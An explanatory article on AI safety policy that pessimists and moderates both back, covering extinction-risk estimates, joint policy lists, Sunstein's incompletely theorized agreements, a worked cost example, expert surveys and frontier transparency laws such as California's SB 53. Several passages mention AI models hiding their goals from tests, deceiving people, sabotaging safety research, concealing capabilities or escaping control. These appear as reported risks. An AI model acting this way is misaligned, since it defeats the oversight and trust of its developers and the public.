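# Policy measures supported by both alignment pessimists and moderates

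## The two groups and the lists they share

Alignment pessimists and moderates are two loose camps among people who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Pessimists think building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, would very probably end in disaster if developers used anything like present methods. Moderates think careful development can probably keep the danger small. The camps disagree about whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be doing this work at all, but people from both have backed some of the same measures, including the publication of safety plans and export controls on AI chips.

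### Frontier models, training compute and alignment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and only a few companies train them. Laws usually identify these companies, called frontier developers, by their revenue and the computing power they use in training.

During training, computers adjust a model's billions or trillions of internal numbers to improve its answers. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It is only a rough guide to how capable, and so how dangerous, a model will be. But regulators use it because companies can count operations before anyone has tested the finished model, and because the calculation needs large buildings full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The forecaster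 Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that their owners could declare (interview summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers intend. Developers cannot program those goals in directly, so they reward a model for behaviour they like and hope it has learned the goals they meant. Kokotajlo argues that a clever model with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to, so developers could run all their tests and find nothing wrong. "Control" means restrictions that should hold even if the model's goals are bad, such as limits on what it can access.

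### The range of opinion

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are near the pessimistic end of the range. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and Soares is its president. In DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, the reporter recalls that at their first meeting Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. According to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), Soares told The Times of London that the probability of extinction on current trends was "at least 95%".

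In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The claim draws on two of Yudkowsky's older ideas. The first is that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so a smarter system is not automatically kinder. The second is that a system that pursues any goal single-mindedly may adopt strategies that harm people. They therefore call for an international treaty that stops the work and controls AI chips as strictly as nuclear weapons. In his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

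Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, is the most prominent moderate. In 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recalls. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. By September 2026 he no longer gave a single figure. He told CNN that the chance of something going wrong is "very low" if the industry and governments take the right paths, but could be higher than the usual estimates if they take the wrong one, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He wants the industry to slow down, but in the same interview he warned that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology and raise the odds again, according to NDTV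 Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026).

Some safety researchers at the laboratories give estimates of the same order. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and he says that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, says 10% to 20%. These positions are moderate only by the standards of this debate, since, as Axios points out, almost nobody would accept such odds of disaster from a plane or a drug.

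Many people, such as Kokotajlo, fit neither description well. He left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, he puts the chance that the current path ends in catastrophes such as human extinction at about 70%. Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, a consultancy's blog post based on a transcript, clarifies that the figure covers any very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, not only extinction. Kokotajlo thinks researchers could probably solve alignment given enough time, but he does not expect them to get it.

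Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, holds a similar view. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his message as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano wants them to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution during the period of fastest progress.

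These figures are not directly comparable. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some speakers mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Hubinger's figure has a ten-year limit, while Soares's has none. Most importantly, the figures depend on different conditions. Suppose somebody thinks that a reckless race would end in catastrophe half the time, that careful development would do so one time in fifty, and that the two are equally likely. Their overall figure is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.26, close to Amodei's 25%, even though they regard the careful path as fairly safe. (The inputs are illustrative and not Amodei's own.) Yudkowsky and Soares think the careful path is hardly safer than the reckless one as long as the methods resemble today's, and this is the main disagreement between the two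 ends of the range. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. Hinton calls such numbers a "wild guess", and Yudkowsky, who has given a figure of 99.5%, has told people to stop making them up.

People who doubt the premise fall outside the range. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

### What counts as evidence of agreement

A jointly written text is the best evidence of what people agree on, because every author has accepted every sentence. A careful one also marks where the authors disagree. But a joint text commits only the few people who wrote it, and they may have agreed on a word like "transparency" without deciding which documents a company must publish or what happens if it refuses.

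Separate endorsements of the same bill settle those details, since a bill has to name the duty, the deadline and the penalty, but they don't establish motive. A company may support a mild bill to head off a harsher one, while a pessimist supports it as a small step towards a ban. An endorser may also dislike half of the bill.

A statement signed by hundreds or thousands of people can show broad support, but it is usually only a sentence or two long, and readers easily infer too much from it. In 2023 Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a sentence calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* cites those signatures as proof that the signatories share Soares's view. But Hinton's own estimate is 10% to 20%, not 95%. He agrees with Soares that the problem deserves attention,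 which is a much weaker claim. The 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence commits its signatories to more than that, though it doesn't specify how the prohibition would be enforced.

### Three lists

The earliest of three lists worth comparing comes from Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (2024), they wanted "doomers", who fear extinction, to stop fighting "ethicists", who care about harms that AI already does, such as surveillance and miserable working conditions for data labourers. They argued that the feud was making way for technology lobbyists. This dispute is different from the one between pessimists and moderates.

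Arnold and Toner's agenda began with better pay, funding and hiring for public servants who deal with AI, and with research into measurement, since companies could cherry-pick flattering results from unstandardised tests. They proposed independent auditors and a public body to oversee them, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. Federal agencies would buy certain AI systems only if an auditor had certified them. Arnold and Toner also wanted a public system for tracking incidents, with powers to investigate, along with disclosure of training data, test results and risk management, and clear rules on who pays when AI causes damage. Neither side signed the agenda, which was their own judgement of what both could accept, based on their research and conversations with advocates.

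The 2025 list has a more surprising origin. In April of that year, two long documents gave opposite pictures of the next decade. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, as electricity did, and that most of its benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side argued against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that control without alignment is enough to manage the risk.

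In July 2025 CSET hosted a two-day workshop where people from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term. They were surprised to find none, according to the notes to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine Asterisk published in November 2025. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who attended, drafted the article. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland from the *AI 2027* team then revised it with Narayanan and Kapoor until all of them thought it represented their views.

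The authors agree that nobody has solved alignment for current systems and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They want frontier developers to be required to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to examine models both during training and at the end of it. They also ask for stronger whistleblower protection, legal safe harbours for outside researchers, and enough technical expertise in government to follow the industry. They would not let current AI run critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres on its own. They also think a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI improves rapidly by doing AI research out of public view, would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such a loop to run into real-world bottlenecks, but they still want governments to watch for it.

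Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor think control measures will help manage AI's effects even if alignment stays unsolved, while Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect control to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. The forecasts in the article are also dated. When they wrote it, all the authors thought strong AGI, roughly a system that can do virtually everything a top human can, would probably not arrive before 2029. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research, a related milestone, was the end of 2028. The policy points should still hold, because the authors chose measures they thought sensible whichever forecast came true.

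Narayanan and Kapoor belong to neither worried camp, so the article shows wider agreement than one between pessimists and moderates. But it doesn't establish what those two groups think, because nobody from MIRI or speaking for a frontier developer helped write it. A chief executive whose estimate of the risk falls between Kokotajlo's and Narayanan's may still oppose audits that both of them support, because the executive's own company would be audited.

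The latest list comes from Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) describes the leading federal proposals, some of them bipartisan.

| | Arnold and Toner, August 2024 | Asterisk article, November 2025 | Federal proposals in AP, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agreement | "Doomers" and "ethicists", in the writers' judgement | Worried forecasters and sceptics, writing together | No consensus yet |
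| Disclosure | Training data, test results, risk practices | Safety measures, and reasons for thinking a system safe | Transparency rules for high-risk models |
| Outside audits | Yes, with a public body over the auditors | Yes, during training and at its end | Continuous independent evaluation of frontier models |
| Incidents | Public tracking system with investigatory powers | Fast release of incident information | Mandatory reporting |
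| Whistleblowers | Not listed | Stronger protection | Not listed |
| Government's role | Expertise, funding, measurement research | Expertise, tracking of the industry, model evaluation | Federal safety standards |
| Liability | Developers pay for unreasonable risks | Not listed | Not listed |
| Secret self-improvement | Not listed | Governments should watch for it | Not listed |
| Stopping a system | Not listed | Not listed | "Kill switch" at certain companies |
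| Chip controls or tracking | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Halt or ban | Not listed | Not listed | Separate Sanders bill to ban superintelligence |

Disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting appear in every column, which is decent evidence that they appeal to people with very different fears. An empty cell is weaker evidence that a measure lacks support. AP was describing leading proposals, so its omission of whistleblower protection does not show that anybody in Congress opposes it.

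The 2025 article's omission of chip controls and a halt is less likely to be chance. It gives no reason, but Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument suggests one. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that people need not worry so much about the speed of capability development and should concentrate on deployment. A halt acts on development, and limits on chips mostly do too. Kokotajlo does want such measures. His incremental wish list of July 2026, as Rodriguez and Cox report it, includes whistleblower protection and government capacity, which are in the joint article. It also includes chip tracking and a cap on the share of compute that companies use for research, perhaps 20%, with the rest serving customers.

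On export controls, his list has the odd entry "enforcing or repealing", so even he does not simply support them. In November 2026 he debated Ege Erdil, a researcher who puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the host, Patel (2026), had expected a fight but found that they agreed on a good deal, including that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will need a global treaty. That view is in tension with denying China chips.

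Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that even the "easy" measures would be a huge challenge in practice. A year after the joint article, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which of the core ideas could become law, and lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should override state rules.

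## Why people who disagree about the danger can support the same measure

People can accept the same rule without agreeing on the reason for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), and the joint article in Asterisk is an example.

### Agreement without a shared reason

Sunstein was thinking mainly about courts. Judges disagree about liberty, equality and the purpose of punishment, but they still have to decide cases together, and quickly. They do this by agreeing on the result and a modest explanation for it, without settling the deep theory. People often agree on laws in the same way. One person wants to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and another because an obscure plant might yield a medicine, and all of them can vote for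 the same law.

The United States Sentencing Commission is one of his examples. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by what offenders deserve, and they had no evidence linking small changes in sentences to crime prevention. So they gave up on a general theory and based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges were already handing down.

People can also share a principle but disagree about cases, as when they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. This is common in AI policy, where almost everybody supports "safety" but people disagree once a proposal specifies what a company must do. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people who disagree on an abstraction can reach agreement by moving to something more particular.

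Such agreements also make losing bearable. People who lose a case decided on narrow grounds "lose a decision, but not the world", because the ruling doesn't reject their whole outlook. In the same way, backing incident reporting doesn't commit a pessimist to the view that developers can manage superintelligence, or a moderate to the view that they can't. But Sunstein warned that agreement doesn't make a rule good. A ban on work by people under twenty would be a bad rule even if everyone agreed on what it meant.

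AI policy researchers have since applied the idea to the quarrel between "ethicists" and "doomers". They argue that it suits cases where the underlying disagreement won't be resolved soon and a practical problem can't wait. They suggested norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, and policies against AI-made disinformation. They also point to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The scientists behind it stayed united on concrete policy goals, kept in contact with their Soviet counterparts, and persuaded officials. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a public row in 2003 that left outsiders with a caricature of the field.

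The same researchers give reasons for caution. Nobody has worked out the limits of this kind of agreement, so it may collapse when circumstances change. Settling early on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. In the worst case, the agreement stays at the level of vague principles, hiding the dispute without producing any policy.

Pessimists and moderates fit the conditions fairly well, since nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe and both groups think the next few years matter. Unlike Sunstein's judges, who disagree largely about values, they mostly want the same outcome and disagree about how likely it is. That makes it possible to calculate when two people with very different estimates should reach the same answer.

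### Information, time and the ability to act later

Most of the measures that both groups support give outsiders information that only the company had, through published safety plans, incident reports or calls from whistleblowers. A moderate may expect the news to be manageable and want regulators to learn what works, while a pessimist expects it to be bad and wants people to hear it early. The information might also reduce the disagreement. The two teams behind the joint article are working on measurements that would help show which of their forecasts is coming true.

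Other measures slow AI development to allow more time, which many moderates also want. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. This agreement between pessimists and moderates is fragile, however, because the value of the extra time depends on how people use it. Someone who expects careful work on methods close to today's to solve alignment will want to use the time for that work, while someone who thinks those methods can't succeed will want to use it to negotiate a halt.

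A measure can make it easier to change the pace of AI development later without changing it now. For example, governments might hire experts, give agencies new legal powers, or keep records of where AI chips are. People can support such measures while disagreeing about whether anyone should ever stop AI development, as long as they agree that a government should be able to stop it if it decides to.

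### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI, and his colleague Charlie Bullock have written the fullest argument for this last kind of measure. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

1. AI might bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to govern them.
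3. A technology with such military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

They conclude that governments should hold back from heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear.

Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in how much it would spend. The only downside that worries them is lost innovation, and they think their measures would cause very little of it. So they want governments to spend almost without limit on anything that improves the odds of a good outcome. They argue that a measure would be justified many times over even if it had a 95% chance of wasting the money.

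Their list includes confidential reporting to a government office, whistleblower protections, independent testing of models, and security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also includes hiring more experts than current rules require, perhaps with a reserve corps for emergencies. They oppose sweeping federal preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws, until there are federal rules to replace the state ones.

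Winter and Bullock also want agencies, rather than legislators, to define a "frontier model", because agencies can update a definition faster. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that voters have less control over agencies than over legislators.

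Winter and Bullock think an international ban on frontier development would be a bad policy, but they still ask its supporters to back their measures. They argue that these measures, unlike a ban, have a realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. Bullock (2026) admits in a shorter version that the plan does not go far enough for someone confident that strict regulation is worth its costs, but says it would still be better than the status quo.

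Opponents object that officials who acquire new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting rules and better hiring are less open to abuse than weightier powers, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They still take the danger seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers out of their plan, citing the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company over a contract negotiation. They admit that an executive might badly need such powers in a real emergency.

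A pessimist should be bothered that the plan would give governments people who can recognise a disaster in the making but doesn't say what those people could legally do to stop it. Winter and Bullock say governments can't wait until the risks are obvious to start building capacity, because by then it will be too late. A pessimist can say the same about restrictions. If a model hides its goals, or AI systems speed up AI research within months, the need for restrictions may become clear only after the chance to act has gone.

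Experts on foreign policy don't expect governments to act early either. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that over 70% of those surveyed think a serious AI accident is the most likely trigger for change. Only 5% expect domestic institutions to keep up with the technology. These are forecasts rather than endorsements of any measure, but if they are right, governments will make their biggest decisions in a hurry, which is the situation Winter and Bullock want them to prepare for.

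### An invented example

Simple arithmetic shows that two people can disagree widely about the danger and still support the same measure. The numbers here are invented and don't estimate any real risk.

Let p be the chance that unrestrained development ends in catastrophe. A catastrophe costs 100 units. A halt costs 10 and always prevents the catastrophe. A government can also pay 0.5 for a warning measure, such as an incident-reporting system, which catches 30% of real dangers. When it catches one, the government halts development and loses 10 instead of 100, so it saves 90. When there is no danger, the measure still gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and the government wastes 10 on an unnecessary halt. Compared with doing nothing:

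Value of the warning measure = p × 0.3 × 90 − (1 − p) × 0.05 × 10 − 0.5

Value of an immediate halt = 100p − 10

The first formula simplifies to 27.5p − 1, which is positive when p is above about 3.6%. An immediate halt is better than doing nothing when p is above 10%. The warning measure is the best of the three choices when p is between about 3.6% and 12.4%. Above that, an immediate halt is best, although the warning measure is still better than doing nothing.

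| | Moderate, p = 5% | Pessimist, p = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the government does nothing | 5 | 80 |
| Gain from the warning measure | +0.4 | +21 |
| Gain from an immediate halt | −5 | +70 |
| Share of real dangers the measure must catch to be worth having | 22% | Under 1% |
| False-alarm rate at which the measure stops being worth having | 9% | None |

Both people vote for the warning measure, but only the pessimist votes for the halt. For the pessimist, the warning measure is a poor substitute for a halt, because it cuts the expected loss from 80 to 59, while a halt would cut it to 10. Voting for the warning measure therefore makes sense for the pessimist only if a halt isn't on offer. If backing the measure eliminated any chance of a halt, as some pessimists fear, it would be worthwhile only if that chance had been below 30% (0.3 × 70 = 21).

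Pessimists would dispute the 30%, because a model that hides its goals might get past a warning system in the cases that matter. On these numbers, though, somebody who puts the risk at 80% should support the measure even if it catches only one real danger in a hundred, because so much is at stake. The moderate's support is much less secure and disappears if the measure catches fewer than 22% of real dangers.

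The example also assumes that the government acts on every warning. If it acts on only half of them, true or false, the measure is worth about −0.06 to the moderate and about +10 to the pessimist. A survey of 111 national security practitioners, mostly current or former US officials, gives some reason to worry about this (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Respondents saw no existing process for deciding how to respond to a sign that humans were losing control of AI. They also split evenly, 39% to 39%, on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI. So a moderate who wants incident reports has good reason to want officials who can act on them too.

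Libertarians would reject the 5% false-alarm rate as too low. If regulators tend to see dangers that aren't there, unnecessary halts become common, and above a rate of roughly 9% the measure is a net loss for the moderate. The pessimist would keep it at any false-alarm rate, having wanted a halt anyway.

The relative sizes of the harms matter at least as much as p. Anyone who shares Amodei's fear of going too slowly will rate the harm of a halt above 10. If it is 40, the moderate should reject both the halt and the warning measure, which is then worth having only if p is above 12.5%. But someone who counts all the future generations lost in an extinction might rate the harm of a catastrophe at 1,000. With the halt back at 10, a person with p = 5% would then gain about 14 from the measure and 40 from an immediate halt, and should want to halt now. Two people with the same estimate of the risk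 can therefore disagree about a halt. The assumption that a halt always works is also generous, since governments would have to enforce it everywhere and keep it going until somebody had solved alignment.

### What surveys of experts show

Surveys of experts can show whether those who disagree about the danger support the same measures. They mostly ask about safety practices and rules, unlike public polls about banning superintelligence.

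*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) is the early reference point, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It is based on a survey sent to 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied rated their agreement with 50 statements about what laboratories should do. The statements concerned good conduct by companies, and someone can think a company should do something without wanting a law that requires it.

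*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked experts how well specific measures would work. They judged a wide range of measures effective, and at least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible. But a feasible measure may still not be worth its cost, and the companies that would bear the cost were barely represented. About 41% of the sample came from universities, 40% from non-profits and only 8% from industry.

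A survey from the following year covered more of the industry but asked about beliefs rather than measures. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that "technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks", and agreement was high among safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. Only 17% agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time. These results show goodwill towards safety research, but a company researcher could agree with the first statement, reject the second and still oppose every measure in this debate.

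The most useful recent survey is of national security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology ran it from 30 April to 15 July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Respondents rated ways of reducing catastrophic AI risk from one (not effective) to five (highly effective). Model testing and evaluation did best, with 74% giving it a four or five according to the report's detailed finding and 79% according to its overview of the same section. Technical safeguards followed, at 69% and 74% respectively. International coordination came last, at 44%, and opinions on it varied widely. These ratings measure expected effectiveness, so they are indirect evidence of support. On a more direct question, 61% favoured the United States pursuing arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and 10% were against.

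The same people disagreed sharply about the danger. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Of the respondents, 26% put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050 at 10% or higher, while most put it lower. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

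The invented example predicts this pattern of strong agreement on testing and little agreement on how fast to go. But the headline findings of these surveys don't break down support for a measure by how high people estimate the risk to be. The closest the national security survey comes is comparing each person's estimate of the catastrophe risk with the highest risk they would accept. Of the 56 people who gave both, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit, but this doesn't show which measures they wanted.

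In the detailed figures, 26% of respondents did not rate testing a four or five, and 26% put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. It would be odd if these were the same people, but the headline percentages alone don't rule it out.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests surveying American and Chinese AI experts about which risks they believe in and which methods they find most promising for each. Its authors expect contradictory answers and no clear majority, but they think the survey might reveal unexpected common ground. If the experts also estimated the risk, the survey could show whether pessimists and moderates support the same measures.

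## Laws that make AI developers publish their safety plans and test results

Frontier developers do much of their own testing, so outsiders learn the results only if a company chooses to release them or a law requires it to. California was the first American state to pass such a law for the most capable models. New York and Illinois have followed, and the European Union's rules require developers to disclose more to regulators and less to the public.

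### What SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text.

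The revenue and compute thresholds will miss some companies. A start-up with a powerful model and little revenue has only light duties, and a rich company that reaches the same capability with less compute has none. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that lawmakers should regulate large AI companies rather than models. The software around a model and the computing power used to run it also affect what it can do, so a rule tied to training compute may soon be out of date. SB 53 partly follows the company-based approach, since its main duties fall on big companies, but a company must still meet the compute threshold to be covered at all. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

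A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

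The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. SB 53 lets each company set its own danger thresholds and safeguards but requires the company to comply with them. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification.

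A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all of this in the system card, the technical document that the main laboratories already release with their models.

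"Deploy" here means making the model available to a third party. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

No official has to approve any of these documents. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish them, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The fine depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is under 0.2% of annual revenue for any company liable to pay it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must publish but faces no fine under that clause.

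### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became much more like SB 53 when the legislature amended it. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and sets higher fines for repeat offenders. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as largely modelled on the other two laws. Developers sell their models nationwide, so the three states have in effect set a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

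The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", whatever the developer's revenue, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice (2025) explains how to do this, and companies that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way.

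| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Same thresholds | Providers of models presumed to carry systemic risk, above 10^25 operations | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, and a report with each release | Safety framework, and a report with each release | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Safety framework, a report with each release, and some audit results |
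| What the regulator sees | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Filings to the new office | Full framework, and a model report before release | Regular summaries of internal-use risk |
| Outside check | None required | Oversight office, no compulsory audit | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Annual independent audit |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Separate limit for repeat violations |
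| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2027, with framework and audits from January 2028 |

The EU and the three states rely on different readers to check developers' safety plans. In California, a journalist or a rival company can read a developer's plan and complain if the developer breaks it. In the EU, the main reader is the Commission's AI Office, which sees far more information and can impose far larger fines, but the public has to trust it to review that information and impose those fines.

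### Why moderates and pessimists both want disclosure

Some of the clearest early evidence of agreement is *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, an essay that Kokotajlo and Ball wrote for Time in October 2024. Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, while Ball had opposed it. They asked companies to disclose when models still in development reach major new capabilities, to publish the goals and behaviour they train their models for, to publish their arguments that a model is safe, and to protect whistleblowers.

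Ball fears bad regulation more than most, and his reasons reflect that. *Be It Enacted*, his proposal for a federal law in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, would require frontier developers to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks. Companies with widely used models would also have to publish a specification of how those models should behave. Developers could otherwise build as they liked. In exchange, the law would halt several kinds of state AI law for three years.

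Anthropic backed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 because the risks weren't yet clear enough for precise regulation, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. On this view, regulators can compare the published plans, see which practices work and turn the good ones into law. California's legislators made a similar argument in the preamble to SB 53, where they wrote of building an "evidence environment" and accepted that they might need further laws.

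Fist, Khan and colleagues support the same measure in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, although they aren't sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm. They want the government and the public to see more of how companies use AI to automate AI research, because this would have few downsides even if the danger turns out to be small.

Kokotajlo wants people to find out what companies are building while they can still react. The blogger Zvi, who is closer to the pessimists than to Amodei, values the risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google have released. They often reveal information that is very alarming or embarrasses the company. He strongly supports requiring these reports and having independent auditors check them. He also thinks even the best company practices are "woefully inadequate", so he reads the reports partly as evidence against the companies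 that write them.

These motives lead to different views on timing. A moderate who wants to learn which safeguards work can wait for a report published at release, but a pessimist who fears that a model might do serious harm inside the company needs information months earlier. Kokotajlo and Ball's first request, which was about models in development, is the one that SB 53 does least to satisfy. The joint article in Asterisk also recommends telling the public quickly about capability trends and safety incidents.

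### What the California law has produced

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's own system for classifying risk. The framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53, which forbids developers from breaking their own frameworks.

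OpenAI denied this, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company read its framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

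The Midas Project replied that OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, while an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that if the wording was unclear, the company should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

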